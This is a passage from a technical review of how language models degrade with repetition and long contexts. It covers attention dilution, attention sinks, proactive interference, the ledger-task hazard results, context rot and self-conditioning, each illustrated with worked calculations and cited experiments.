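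All of these tests used single-token words in blocks of at most 30. In a log with several hundred records, each record contains many tokens, the records are not quite identical, and the model usually has to judge them rather than name a word from them. Wang's result shows that a response can decline with repetition in this artificial setting, but not how large the effect would be in a log.

### Attention dilution

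Attention dilution is the fall in the attention each item receives as more items compete for it. Its arithmetic implies that more copies should strengthen the response, even though dilution seems like a natural explanation for the decline.

An attention head gives each item a weight proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Suppose that one copy of a word has a score of 2 and that 100 other items have a score of 0. The copy has a weight of e², or 7.39, and each other item has a weight of 1. The copy's share of the attention is

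7.39 / (7.39 + 100) = 0.069

With 30 copies, the share of all the copies together is

(30 × 7.39) / (30 × 7.39 + 100) = 0.69

and each copy has a share of 0.023. So each copy gets only a third of what the single copy got, but the word as a whole gets ten times as much. If all the copies have the same value vector, the head now passes on ten times as much of that vector. Dilution weakens the individual copy and strengthens the word.

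Wang found much the same pattern in the causal models when measuring last-layer attention from the displaced position to the block. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, attention per copy fell from 0.054 with three copies to 0.016 with 30, while the total for the block rose from 0.109 to 0.471. (The totals match attention per copy multiplied by N − 1, so they apparently leave out one copy.) If the block had received a fixed amount of attention, each of the 30 copies would have received only about 0.005. The total rose from 0.061 to 0.292 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 0.030 to 0.242 in OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.089 to 0.143 in ModernBERT-large.

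Dilution alone can't explain the decline. Between 5 and 30 copies, the block's share of attention in Qwen2.5-1.5B more than tripled, while the probability of the noun halved. The noun also became less likely in ModernBERT-large, where the block's share hardly changed over the same range.

Additional copies could also weaken the response by crowding out the rest of the prompt. In the worked example, the 100 other items' share of attention falls from 93% to 31%, and in a real prompt those items include the sentence that asks for the word. With less attention on that sentence, the model may have a weaker signal about what to do with "river". Another possibility is that the copies do not all contribute the same vector. The thirtieth "river" has attended to 29 earlier ones, and its value vector may represent a long meaningless series more than a river. A third possibility is that some heads or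 neurons counteract a continuing repetition, more strongly as it goes on. Wang's attention figures cover only ten words per model, and they cannot be used to choose between these explanations because Wang recorded the attention but did not change it. If crowding out is the cause, artificially restoring the attention to the new sentence should bring the noun's probability back.

### Why further copies eventually make no difference

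*Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable* (Hu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) considers prompts made up of a question, N identical copies of a statement that asserts some answer, and a fixed ending. It proves that as N grows, the model's internal vector at the ending and its next-token probabilities approach fixed limits, so the response eventually settles, however it changes at first.

The basic reason is that attention is an average. In the example above, the copies' combined share is 0.69 with 30 copies, 0.88 with 100 and 0.99 with 1,000, and adding more after that barely changes it. The full proof is more complicated because, in most current models, a copy's score also depends on how far back it is. With rotary encoding, the usual method of encoding positions, the score oscillates with distance but stays within bounds, so its average over a very large number of copies approaches a fixed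 value. Hu and colleagues show that the first layer therefore converges and that its output becomes almost the same from copy to copy, so the argument can be repeated for the next layer. The theorem assumes an unlimited context, so it doesn't establish how soon a real model gets near the limit.

The limit depends on the question. Hu and colleagues compare the score of the asserted answer with the score of the model's original answer. If the original still scores higher at the limit, no amount of repetition will change the model's answer, but if it scores lower, enough repetition will. Repeating a claim therefore does not work like collecting independent evidence for it. They used an estimate of the limit to predict what six models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters would answer after 500 to 1,000 copies. On average, 80% to 86% of these predictions were right.

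This agrees with the levelling off in Wang's adjacent probe and does not conflict with the fall in the displaced one, because the theorem allows a response to approach its limit from either side. A probability may climb steadily toward the limit, or overshoot it after a few copies and then fall back. Wang stopped at 30 copies, so it is unknown where the falling curves level off.

In *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) had earlier proved a theorem about a related loss of sensitivity, which they call representational collapse. If the influence of position fades with distance, the model's final vectors for a sequence and for the same sequence with its last token repeated once more become arbitrarily close as the sequence grows.

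Suppose a head attends equally to a single 0 and the fifty 1s that follow it. The 1s receive 50/51 of its attention, or 0.9804. With one more 1, their share is 51/52, or 0.9808. Many models store numbers in a 16-bit format in which neighbouring values just below 1 are about 0.004 apart, so both shares round to the same number, and the fifty-first copy makes no difference to this head.

When Barbero and colleagues gave Gemma 7B sequences of 1s, the difference between the final vectors shrank almost to the limit of numerical precision at a length of about 50. Varying the digits delayed this convergence, and adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors well apart. They also gave Gemini 1.5, then one of Google's leading models, a long series of 1s ending in a 0 and asked for the last element. At about 300 elements, the model began to answer 1. It did better when the 0 came first, when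 the prompt included a hint to check carefully, or when the series alternated between 1s and 0s.

Barbero and colleagues explain the advantage of the first position by counting the paths from each token to the final prediction. Information from an early token can travel through every later token and layer, while information from the last token has only one path. This is another reason, besides rounding, why a model may miss something different at the end of a uniform series.

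Collapse could explain why a response stops changing, because a model that can't distinguish 50 copies from 51 must respond to both in the same way. But it could not explain why the probability of "river" falls between five copies and 30.

### Long runs of a single token

The change can be much more abrupt when a model has to repeat one word for a very long time. It may abandon the word and produce unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov et al., 2025) calls this repeated-token divergence and traces it to attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives far more attention than its content justifies. Sinks seem to be useful because an attention head's weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant, and a sink can absorb the excess.

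In Llama 2, a sink forms in three steps:

1. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself. The output of the first attention layer therefore contains only its own value vector, which makes it different from the output at later tokens.
2. In the next layer, two neurons respond to this difference and add a very large vector to the first token.
3. Later heads give this unusually large vector much of their attention.

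A long run of one token sets off the same steps. The average of many identical vectors is the vector itself, so deep inside the run the first layer's output is nearly the same as for a single token at the start of a text. The neurons then respond to each repeated token as they would to the first. When Yona and colleagues switched off these neurons, the abnormally large vectors shrank. They also devised a correction that holds one of the neurons at an ordinary level except at the first token. It prevented the divergence in their examples and changed scores on standard tests by less than two points.

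This mechanism is unlikely to explain Wang's decline, because it needs many more copies. Yona and colleagues needed 450 repeats to produce a sink in Llama 1, 1,000 in Llama 2, 1,200 in a Mistral model and 4,000 in Llama 3. Some words produced no sink in Llama 2. In most of Wang's models, the displaced response had started to fall by 10 or 20 copies.

The effect also depends on an almost complete lack of variety. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) tested the role of self-attention by forcing the sixteenth token of ordinary text to attend only to itself. In Llama-3.2-3B, this raised the share of attention heads for which the token was a sink from 0.1% to 74%. They then gave five models sequences of identical tokens. In Llama-3.2-3B, the internal vectors were extremely large at every position but returned to normal after a single different token. Two other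 models behaved the same way, and in the other two the effect was weaker and depended on the tokens. A log record contains many different tokens, so a thousand similar records should not have this effect, although none of these studies tested such records.

### Activations inside Qwen3-4B

Language models might still respond less to repetition internally, even when their output does not show it. One experimenter looked for this in Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, and described the results in two posts. An online forum rejected both under its rule against text that relies heavily on language models.

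The experimenter repeated the sentence "The dog barks every night" 20 times and measured the size of the feed-forward block's output vector at each "dog". In other versions, unrelated sentences or paraphrases came between the repeats. The table gives the change in size over each series for the six layers in the study. An asterisk marks changes without a statistically significant trend.

| Layer | Repeats in a row | Unrelated sentences between | Paraphrases between |
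|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −43% | −34% | −25% |
| 10 | −43% | −3%* | −23% |
| 20 | −16% | +13%* | −9% |
| 30 | −35% | −34% | 0%* |
| 34 | +10%* | +8%* | +36%* |
| 35 | +45% | +78% | +29%* |

The experimenter concluded that the earlier layers habituate and that the last one amplifies repetition to predict the next word. The fall in layer 10 is shaped like a habituation curve, with the largest changes early. The rise in layer 35 would also fit in-context copying, since the model has to predict "barks" at that point and gives it a higher probability with each copy.

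But the position of the first "dog" could also explain the falls. It is the second word of the text and can attend only to "The" and to itself. Kiya and colleagues show that activations can be abnormal where attention has few different tokens to mix, so the first measurement may have been too high. In that case, we would expect a fast drop to a stable level with or without repetition. In layer 30, the fall was practically the same when unrelated sentences separated the repeats, which also suggests that something other than close repetition caused it. The paraphrases fit this explanation less well, because layer 30 showed no fall even though the first sentence was the same. However, "dog" had a different grammatical role in many of the paraphrases, including the last.

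A better control would begin with a page of unrelated text, so that the first "dog" is not near the start. It would also include a series of equal length in which "dog" appears in the same positions but in a different sentence each time. The study covers only one word, one sentence and one model, and the size of a vector does not show how much it affects the output. The study gives a reason to run a larger experiment, but it is very weak evidence for habituation.

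### Semantic satiation in people

When people repeat a word many times, it often starts to sound strange and meaningless, which psychologists call semantic satiation. The result of Wang's displaced probe resembles this, because the model can still continue the word easily but becomes less able to use it elsewhere. Wang took the idea for the repeated blocks partly from research on semantic satiation, but does not claim that models and people share a mechanism.

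Researchers disagree about whether satiation affects recognition of the word, its meaning, or the link between them. Tian and Huber (2010), in *Testing an associative account of semantic satiation*, separated these possibilities by asking people to decide quickly whether two words matched. In each list of 20 trials, ten involved the same category. When the category name itself recurred, as in "fruit" and "apple", people gradually became slower on that category than on the others. They remained faster on the repeated category when it recurred through different examples, as in "pear" and "apple", or when the same word recurred but they only had to say whether two words were identical. Since neither the meaning nor the word had weakened on its own, Tian and Huber conclude that the link between them had weakened.

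Other researchers argue that a repeated word loses its meaning because people stop hearing or seeing it properly. Ströberg, Andersen and Wiens (2017), in *Electrocortical N400 Effects of Semantic Satiation*, tried to rule this out by changing the word's letter case and format each time it appeared. They showed 25 people a word 3 or 30 times, followed by a related or an unrelated word. The brain normally responds more strongly to the unrelated word about 400 milliseconds after it appears. This difference was smaller after 30 repetitions, which supports a loss of meaning. However, an earlier study with the same numbers of repetitions had found no change. *Revealing the mechanisms of semantic satiation with deep learning models* describes a simulation that supports the idea that the effect starts at lower levels of processing, but the simulation used an object-recognition network, not a language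 model.

The mechanism proposed for people does not carry over directly to a transformer. In the theory that Tian and Huber tested, recent use makes a connection between neurons temporarily less effective. A language model's weights stay fixed, so the link between "river" and its meaning cannot weaken in this way.

Their experimental design could still be used with language models, however. A researcher could repeat a category name to a model in one condition, present different members of the category in the other, and then measure how well the model matched new words to the category. Wang's pilot included blocks of related words at several lengths, but it measured the probability of a noun already in the prompt, not how well the models matched words to a category.

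## Telling near-identical records apart and keeping count

Wang's blocks were exact copies of one word, but logs and tool results usually contain near-identical records. A model reviewing them has to notice which records are new and track values that change. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested these two abilities over 400 records and scored them separately.

### The ledger task

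The model received the rules of a ledger, in French. Each later message held one record with a four-character code, two integers and a random token. The model had to reply with the count of records so far, the code in capitals, the sum of the integers and a copy of the token. If the code had appeared before, it had to give the count and report a duplicate instead. Serval placed duplicates 5, 40, 150 and 300 steps after the original record, and 95% of the records were new. The model's answers, including the wrong ones, stayed in its context.

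Serval scored three components at every step. Duplicate recognition requires the model to compare the current code with all earlier ones. Local processing (the code and the sum) requires only the current record, and the counter, which always goes up by one, requires only the previous answer.

For each component, Serval estimated the hazard, which is the chance of a first error at a given step:

h(k) = P(error at step k, given no earlier error of the same component)

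The hazard shows whether a model is getting worse. The share of ledgers still free of errors does not, because it falls even when the model stays equally reliable. With a constant hazard of 0.0019 per step, 68% of ledgers would be free of errors after 200 steps and 47% after 400.

The main results come from Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, which completed 20 ledgers on each of two computers. On the first computer, its hazard for duplicate recognition rose from 0.0019 before step 200 (7 first errors in 3,713 steps) to 0.011 afterwards (12 in 1,063). On the second, it rose from 0.0016 to 0.011. The counter was right at all 8,000 steps on both computers. Local processing showed no clear change, although the data do not rule out a doubling of its error rate. Serval chose step 200 as the dividing line after looking at three of the ledgers, but the rise also appears in the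 other 17.

### Missed duplicates and false alarms

The hazard leaves out every error after the first. Serval also counted all the duplicate-recognition errors on the first computer and found about nine times as many after step 200 as before. More than half of the later errors were false alarms, in which the model reported a new code as a duplicate. It did so for 1 of 3,860 new records before step 200 and for 39 of 3,740 afterwards.

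The other late errors were missed duplicates. When a duplicate came 5 or 40 steps after its original, the model missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards, so it did not get worse at these distances. But it missed 20 of 80 at a distance of 150 steps and 8 of 80 at 300, and duplicates this far apart can occur only late in a ledger. Part of the rise in errors therefore comes from the test getting harder. Distance doesn't explain everything, since the model missed fewer duplicates at 300 steps than at 150. The originals of the most distant duplicates were all among the first hundred records, which may be easier to find.

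The false alarms matter for habituation because of stimulus specificity. If a model mistakes a new record for one it has already seen, any decline in its response to old records will carry over to the new one, and it may ignore a record it should report. But the false alarms do not themselves show habituation, because reporting a duplicate is a response and it became more frequent. In-context copying doesn't easily explain the increase either, because most of the earlier answers were ordinary lines and copying would favour another ordinary line.

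Serval's design cannot show what causes the false alarms, because several possible causes increase together. By step 300, the model has been through more exchanges, has a longer context, and has more codes to confuse with a new one. Earlier errors in the context could also make new ones more likely (self-conditioning). The hazard still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, but this left just five late errors on each computer.

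Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, isolated one of these causes. They gave GPT-4.1 a list of 980 pairs, each an invented object and an invented location, then asked it whether each of 1,960 pairs was old or new. Half were new combinations of objects and locations from the list. Some objects and locations belonged to a single pair and others to as many as 20, all mixed at random in the same context. The false-alarm rate was 17% for items that belonged to one pair and 53% for items that belonged to 20, while the model recognized at least 97% of the old pairs in both cases. Overlap between items therefore causes false alarms even when context length stays the same.

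False alarms also increased during the test, from 13% in the first part to 65% in the last, while correct recognition of old pairs rose from 95.5% to 99%. The model became less sensitive to the difference between old and new pairs, and more biased toward answering "old". Near-identical records resemble these new combinations more than they resemble Serval's random codes, because most of their fields have appeared before.

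### What breaks the counter and what restores it

In further runs, Serval inserted extra text before each new record, which stayed in the context only for that step. The table gives the results from the second computer.

| Text before each record | Ledgers | Ledgers with a counter error | Local-processing errors | Hazard for duplicate recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 | 0.77% | 0.0039 |
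| The rules | 8 | 6 | 0.69% | 0.14 |
| The codes seen so far | 20 | 20 | 0.57% | 0.0019 |
| Irrelevant prose and invented codes | 20 | 20 | 0.58% | 0.0048 |

The irrelevant text also broke the counter in 20 of 20 ledgers on the first computer, but it had no clear effect on local processing. At step 100 the text made the prompt only about 14% longer. Without it, the counter stayed correct in contexts far longer than that, so total context length can't have broken the counter.

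Listing the codes seen so far reduced duplicate-recognition errors, but it broke the counter sooner than the irrelevant text did, at a median of step 18 rather than step 114. Serval first suspected that the relevance of the codes caused this. In a follow-up, however, a list in the same format with codes that never occurred in the ledger broke the counter about as early and in the same number of ledgers (19 of 20), though the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a difference.

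When the rules were repeated, the model made a duplicate-recognition error within the first 25 steps of every ledger. It had made none in those steps without the repetition. Serval ran only eight ledgers with repeated rules on the second computer and four on the first, and treats the result as an observation, not a test.

Another follow-up tested what the counter depends on. Shortly after step 100, Serval raised the counter in the model's latest answer by ten. In all 20 ledgers, the model went on counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When an exact reminder of the last valid count came before each later message, the model returned to the right number within one or two steps in all 20 ledgers. The model evidently continues from the last number in its context and does not check it against the number of records. We would therefore expect in-context copying to produce the perfect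 score in the undisturbed ledgers, so that score is weak evidence that the model tracks how many records it has processed.

The reminder also worked when irrelevant text came before every record. Over 200 steps, the counter failed in 15 of 20 ledgers without the reminder, in none with the reminder added each time, and in 19 with neutral text of the same length in its place. A single reminder after the first error was less reliable. Of the 15 ledgers that received one, the counter stayed right to the end in four, was right for at least five steps and then failed again in four, and never recovered in five. In all these tests, the experimenter's program supplied the correct number. An agent would need a similar source, such as a program that does the counting.

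Models seem to track a value much more easily when it is written down. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) asked models to count the identical items in a string, where no single token records the count. Reasoning before answering brought no median gain across 77 matched pairs, yet the same models could track named running values over much longer sequences. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had gpt-oss-120b carry four 32-bit numbers through 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier results. The model reached the correct final result in most of the completed runs.

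### Proactive interference

The false alarms fit what psychologists call proactive interference, in which earlier, similar items make the latest one harder to recall. For example, someone who changes a password every month may type last month's.

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested language models with a stream of updates such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: plunger". The stream covered 46 categories in mixed order, and each category received between 3 and 400 values. At the end, the model had to give the latest value in every category. Accuracy fell roughly as

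accuracy ≈ a − b · log₂(n)

where n is the number of updates per category, and a and b depend on the model. Each doubling of n therefore costs about the same number of percentage points. With few updates, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the latest one. With more updates they came from much earlier in the stream, and eventually the models also gave values that had never appeared.

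More updates also make the context longer, so Wang and Sun kept the stream the same and varied how many categories they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when asked about two categories, and less than 5% of the time when asked about all 46. Length is therefore not the only cause of the errors, but this comparison varied only the number of questions and left the number of outdated values unchanged.

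*When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a better control, comparing prompts that repeatedly assigned new values to one variable with equally long prompts in which the variable never changed. GPT-4o and two open models with about 70 billion parameters made errors after 64 outdated values, but answered every matched prompt correctly. In the same kind of task, 331 of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's 333 errors were outdated values of the right variable.

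### Why outdated values win

The way attention weights are calculated may explain this. Suppose the current value has an attention score 3 points higher than each outdated one, and so gets e³, or about 20, times the weight. Against four outdated values, it gets 20/(20 + 4), or 83%, of the attention they share. Against 256, it gets 20/(20 + 256), or 7%. Unlike identical log lines, which all favour the same continuation, outdated values can together outweigh the one the model needs.

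Guo and colleagues found evidence for this inside the models. They trained a simple classifier to read the current value from a model's last internal vector. When the models answered with an outdated value, the classifier still gave the current one an average probability of 85% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. Shifting attention from the outdated values to the current one raised Llama's accuracy from 42% to 89% without making any correct answer wrong. The shift relied on a program that already had the current value, so it supports the explanation but is not a practical fix.

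In Wang and Sun's experiments, telling the models to ignore all earlier updates to a category raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 updates, and the wrong answers tended to come from updates just before the instruction. Inserting a simulated exchange before the remaining updates worked better. It contained a question about the current values, an invented answer and the start of a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. The recovery looks a little like dishabituation, but the inserted text also marked the earlier updates as part of a finished task.

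Interference and habituation could look alike in a log. If a service reports "healthy" 200 times and then "failed", a model that still calls it healthy may have stopped responding to new records (habituation), or it may have retrieved an old status and reported it with full confidence (interference). Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, found no sign of uncertainty in more than 97% of the wrong answers in their tests. Asking the model for the latest status and, separately, whether anything needs attention would help to tell the two apart.

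### Larger and more recent models

Serval tested one artificial task and one model family, Qwen3, without reasoning and with weights quantized to four bits (stored at lower precision to save memory). After step 173, the hazard for duplicate recognition fell with model size, from 0.013 at 8 billion parameters to 0.0016 at 14 billion and 0.00046 at 32 billion. The two larger models made too few errors to show whether their hazard also rises over a ledger. The counter never failed at 8 or 14 billion parameters but failed in two of 20 ledgers at 32 billion.

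Quantization may have made the results worse. In *Compress and Forget*, Shahrabi-Farahani and Rahmati (2026) found that a different four-bit method lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy after 64 updates from 81% to 68% when the values were words, but caused no such loss when they were numbers. Serval's codes are neither words nor ordinary numbers, so it is unclear which result applies to them.

Reasoning can also help on some tasks. *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) reports that reasoning raised accuracy at counting target items hidden in a text by 28 to 63 percentage points across 12 groups of models, although accuracy still fell when a long text contained many targets. A model can find and list such targets one by one, which is harder to do with a run of identical items.

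Findings differ on which models resist proactive interference. Wang and Sun found that larger models did better and that reasoning helped in only one of four comparisons. Chattaraj and Raj tested 39 models on a similar task and found that size made little difference. Average accuracy fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300. On their scale, which runs to about 188, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170, GPT-5 scored 99 and the older reasoning model o1 scored 22.

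More recent tests show that some reasoning models can handle simple updates. Guo and colleagues found that, with 256 outdated values in the context, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the current value in all 36 cases and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 34, while GPT-4o did so in at most four. GPT-5 may have done better here than in Chattaraj and Raj's test because it had to report one value instead of 46.

Long chains of dependent changes remained difficult. Guo and colleagues also wrote logs of 2,048 operations, many of which moved items between 16 slots, and asked which item was now in a particular slot. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 9 of 40 cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 18. Nine of Opus's 22 failures were due to the limit on output length. Both models were right in all 40 cases when they received the final state directly. The task requires a long, exact calculation, so these failures may not come from interference.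 In one case, Opus correctly traced an item back through 210 moves and then picked the wrong slot.

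## Decline caused by length or earlier errors

A model can get worse at a repetitive task for reasons that have little to do with the repeated stimulus. Each record makes the context longer, and each of the model's mistakes stays in the context, where it can influence later answers. Either effect could cause a gradual decline that looks like habituation.

### The repeated-words task

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on simple tasks with inputs of different lengths. Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant passages so that a model doesn't have to read everything. The company has a commercial interest in showing that long inputs cause problems, but it published the code for its tests.

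In most of the tests, the model had to answer a question from one sentence hidden in a long text. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, even though the question and the sentence stayed the same. It fell faster when the question and the sentence were less similar in meaning, and other sentences that almost answered the question reduced accuracy further.

In Chroma's task most like a repetitive log, the models had to copy a text exactly. The text was one word repeated many times with a different word somewhere in it, such as a single "apples" in a long run of "apple". Chroma used seven pairs of words and 12 lengths from 25 to 10,000 words. It tested the different word at every position in texts of up to 100 words, and at intervals of about 1% of the length in longer texts. The models ran with reasoning off or at its minimum setting.

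The score depended on how many edits would turn the copy into the original. All the models made worse copies of longer texts, and they were most likely to put the odd word in the right place when it came near the beginning. Models often kept writing the common word until they reached the output limit, but some stopped too early. GPT-4 Turbo tended to write too many words for texts of 50 to 250 words, about the right number at 500, and too few beyond that. Most of the Gemini models began to insert unrelated words at around 500 to 750 words. At 5,000 words, Qwen3-8B abandoned one copy and wrote "I need to take a break" again and again, which was a switch from one repetitive loop to another rather than a sign of fatigue.

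The number of repetitions and the lengths of the input and output all grow together in this task, so the results can't show which one causes the errors. Later studies kept the length fixed. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Under Repetition*, found that leading models copied random strings of letters almost perfectly, but often wrote too much or stopped early when strings of the same length contained long runs of one letter. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, repeated a short block of characters until the string was 1,000 characters long, then changed some characters at random. Three leading models copied the string less accurately when more of the blocks remained intact.

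Models that read text aloud also make more errors when the text is repetitive. Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition, Not Length*, paired sentences that repeat a phrase with sentences of the same length in which no word follows itself. With six or more repeats, the models read 18.2% of the repetitive sentences exactly right, compared with 94.3% of the varied ones.

In-context copying explains much of this. Induction heads rely on matches with earlier text, but in a run of "apple" every earlier position matches equally well, so the match gives little indication of how much has been copied or when to stop. In a similar task in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, one model copied up to 420 items exactly and then began to omit whole blocks, while another copied up to 448 and then began to duplicate blocks.

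*Copying Under Repetition* also contains a proof that some transformers can't stop at the right point. In these models, the only information about position is a number added to each attention score, and this number stops changing beyond a certain distance. Because of rounding, further copies of a letter eventually stop changing the next-token probabilities at all. If a model past this threshold is copying 1,000 identical letters and correctly writes the last one after 999 copies, it will write another after 1,000, and so on without end. The proof does not cover rotary encoding, which most current models use, but small models with rotary encoding also failed on long strings of identical letters.

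Repetition causes most of the trouble in this task by making the model lose track of where it is in the sequence. The model has not stopped responding to the repeated word, since it may write "apple" thousands of times too often.

### Length without repetition

Other experiments tried to isolate the effect of length by adding filler that carries no information. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) inserted filler between the information needed to solve a problem and the question about it. With 30,000 tokens in the context, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than with short prompts. The decline was evidently not caused mainly by a failure to find the information.

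Du and colleagues then used blank space as filler, and finally masked it. Masking prevents the model from attending to the filler, but the filler still takes up positions, so the question remains far from the information. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% at adding three numbers from a list, and from 63% to 42% on multiple-choice questions. Across four kinds of task, accuracy fell by at least 7.9 percentage points for both open models.

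Larger commercial models performed better with blank filler. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 made no errors in the addition task at any length. On school mathematics problems, 30,000 blank tokens lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 88% to 81% but raised Gemini's from 83% to 89%.

Neither kind of filler completely isolates the effect of length. A run of 30,000 blank tokens is extremely repetitive, and much longer than the runs that produced attention sinks in Yona and colleagues' experiments. According to Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, masking creates long gaps in the numbering of positions, which models never encounter in training.

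Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in contexts of up to 32,000 tokens and asked for the code. With neutral filler at the full length, Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the correct code 96% to 99% of the time. When Liu masked the same filler, accuracy fell to about 50%. One of the neutral fillers was a single repeated sentence, so neither length nor repetition hurt accuracy in this task.

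Statements in the same format as the answer lowered accuracy much more, to between 11% and 21% in contexts of 8,000 tokens or more. Most of the loss came from statements that gave the river a different code. A log of near-identical records resembles these competing statements more than it resembles neutral filler, so its outdated values may do more harm than its length.

Liu's retrieval experiments used models with at most three billion parameters and don't rule out an effect of length on reasoning. In a smaller test with multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59% without filler. With about 4,000 tokens of filler, it scored 58% when the filler was neutral text, 54% when that text was masked, and 36% when the filler was blank, so blank space is not a neutral baseline.

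Tests on more recent models also suggest that the effect of length depends on the task. *Trained Agentic Context Management* (2026) notes that leading models now get nearly everything right on RULER, a standard long-context test. On a newer test that requires tracking many items, GPT-5.4's performance began to decline beyond about 40,000 tokens. *LEAPS* (2026) reports that recall stayed fairly steady between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, while the ability to track a changing state declined.

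Much longer inputs do not always lower accuracy further. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), a test of reasoning about networks described in long texts, GPT-5.6-Luna scored between 38% and 44% at 200,000, 500,000 and 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, but the drop was not statistically significant. By contrast, in *General Decision Models* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy between 4,000 and 16,000 tokens, and made least use of information in the middle of the text.

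Length could explain any decline over several hundred records, especially if the model has to keep track of changes. Only a control of the same length with varied records can rule out that explanation.

### The constant-error baseline

If a model never gets worse, each step succeeds with the same probability p, whatever happened before. The probability of H steps without an error is then p multiplied by itself H times. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for H gives

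H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call H the horizon length. For a model that gets 99% of steps right and a success rate of one half,

H = ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) = −0.693 / −0.01005 ≈ 69

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, that rises to 693 steps, so a small gain in accuracy can make a much longer task possible. To have an even chance of completing the 196 dependent tool calls in Pai and Xian's experiment, a model would need to be about 99.6% accurate per call.

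As in the ledger task, only a rising error rate per step would show a decline. Suppose the rate starts at 1% and rises by 2% of its value at each step (1%, 1.02%, 1.04% and so on), for instance because the context is getting longer. The probability of an error-free run then falls below one half at step 44, compared with step 69 if the rate stays at 1%.

Earlier errors can make further errors more likely, but they can't cause the first one, because the context contains no errors before it. If the chance of a first error rises during a run, something else must be the cause.

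### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues tested for self-conditioning, the effect of a model's own earlier errors on its later ones, with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to add that word's number to a running sum and reply with only the new sum.

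The models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and had 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect in the first turn, which is easier than the rest because the sum starts at zero. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without an error. By the formula, a 50% chance corresponds to a constant accuracy of about 95.5% per turn. In separate tests, the models could look up a number or add two numbers almost perfectly, turn after turn, but they had trouble when they also had to keep a running sum.

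Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model had updated its previous sum correctly, even if the previous sum was wrong, so one mistake didn't make all the later answers count as wrong. Accuracy by this measure still declined over the run, which could be due to the growing context or to earlier errors.

One experiment separated the effects of length and earlier errors by replacing the model's earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. If the history is entirely correct, a decline since the first turn can't come from earlier errors. If accuracy drops further as the share of errors rises, the errors must be responsible for the further drop, because the length stays the same.

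Both length and earlier errors lowered accuracy. With a correct history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Larger models did better, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were close to perfect. But errors in the history lowered accuracy in these models too, so greater size largely removed the effect of length over 100 turns but not self-conditioning.

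Sinha and colleagues suggest that earlier errors lead to further errors because models are trained to predict the most likely continuation. After a series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is a plausible next line. This resembles in-context copying, except that the model continues a pattern of making errors rather than repeating particular words.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) gives a simple formula for such a process. If q is the error rate with a correct history, and each earlier error adds c to the rate, the average error rate at step t is roughly

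q(1 + c)^(t − 1)

With q = 1% and c = 0.02, the error rate rises to 3.8% at step 69 and 7.1% at step 100. The expected number of errors over the first 69 steps is about 1.5, versus 0.7 if the rate stayed at 1%. The chance of a run with no errors is the same in both cases. The formula is only an intuition, and the paper does not fit it to data.

### What removes the effect of earlier errors

Reasoning removed self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' task. When the Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even if every earlier answer was wrong. The models did not refer back to those answers in their reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards models for correct results, may also have made them less likely to continue whatever is in the context. Working step by step did not prevent self-conditioning in the Gemma 3 models, which had no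 reasoning mode. Asking them to check their previous sums helped at first but used up their context sooner.

Reasoning may not be enough in harder tasks. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed failed attempts in the contexts of 11 models and measured performance on eight reasoning tasks. Performance fell by 10% to 20%, and the new errors were similar in structure to the old ones. This happened even when a model had correctly recognized that the earlier attempt was wrong. A failed attempt may be harder to ignore than a wrong sum because it also suggests a way to proceed.

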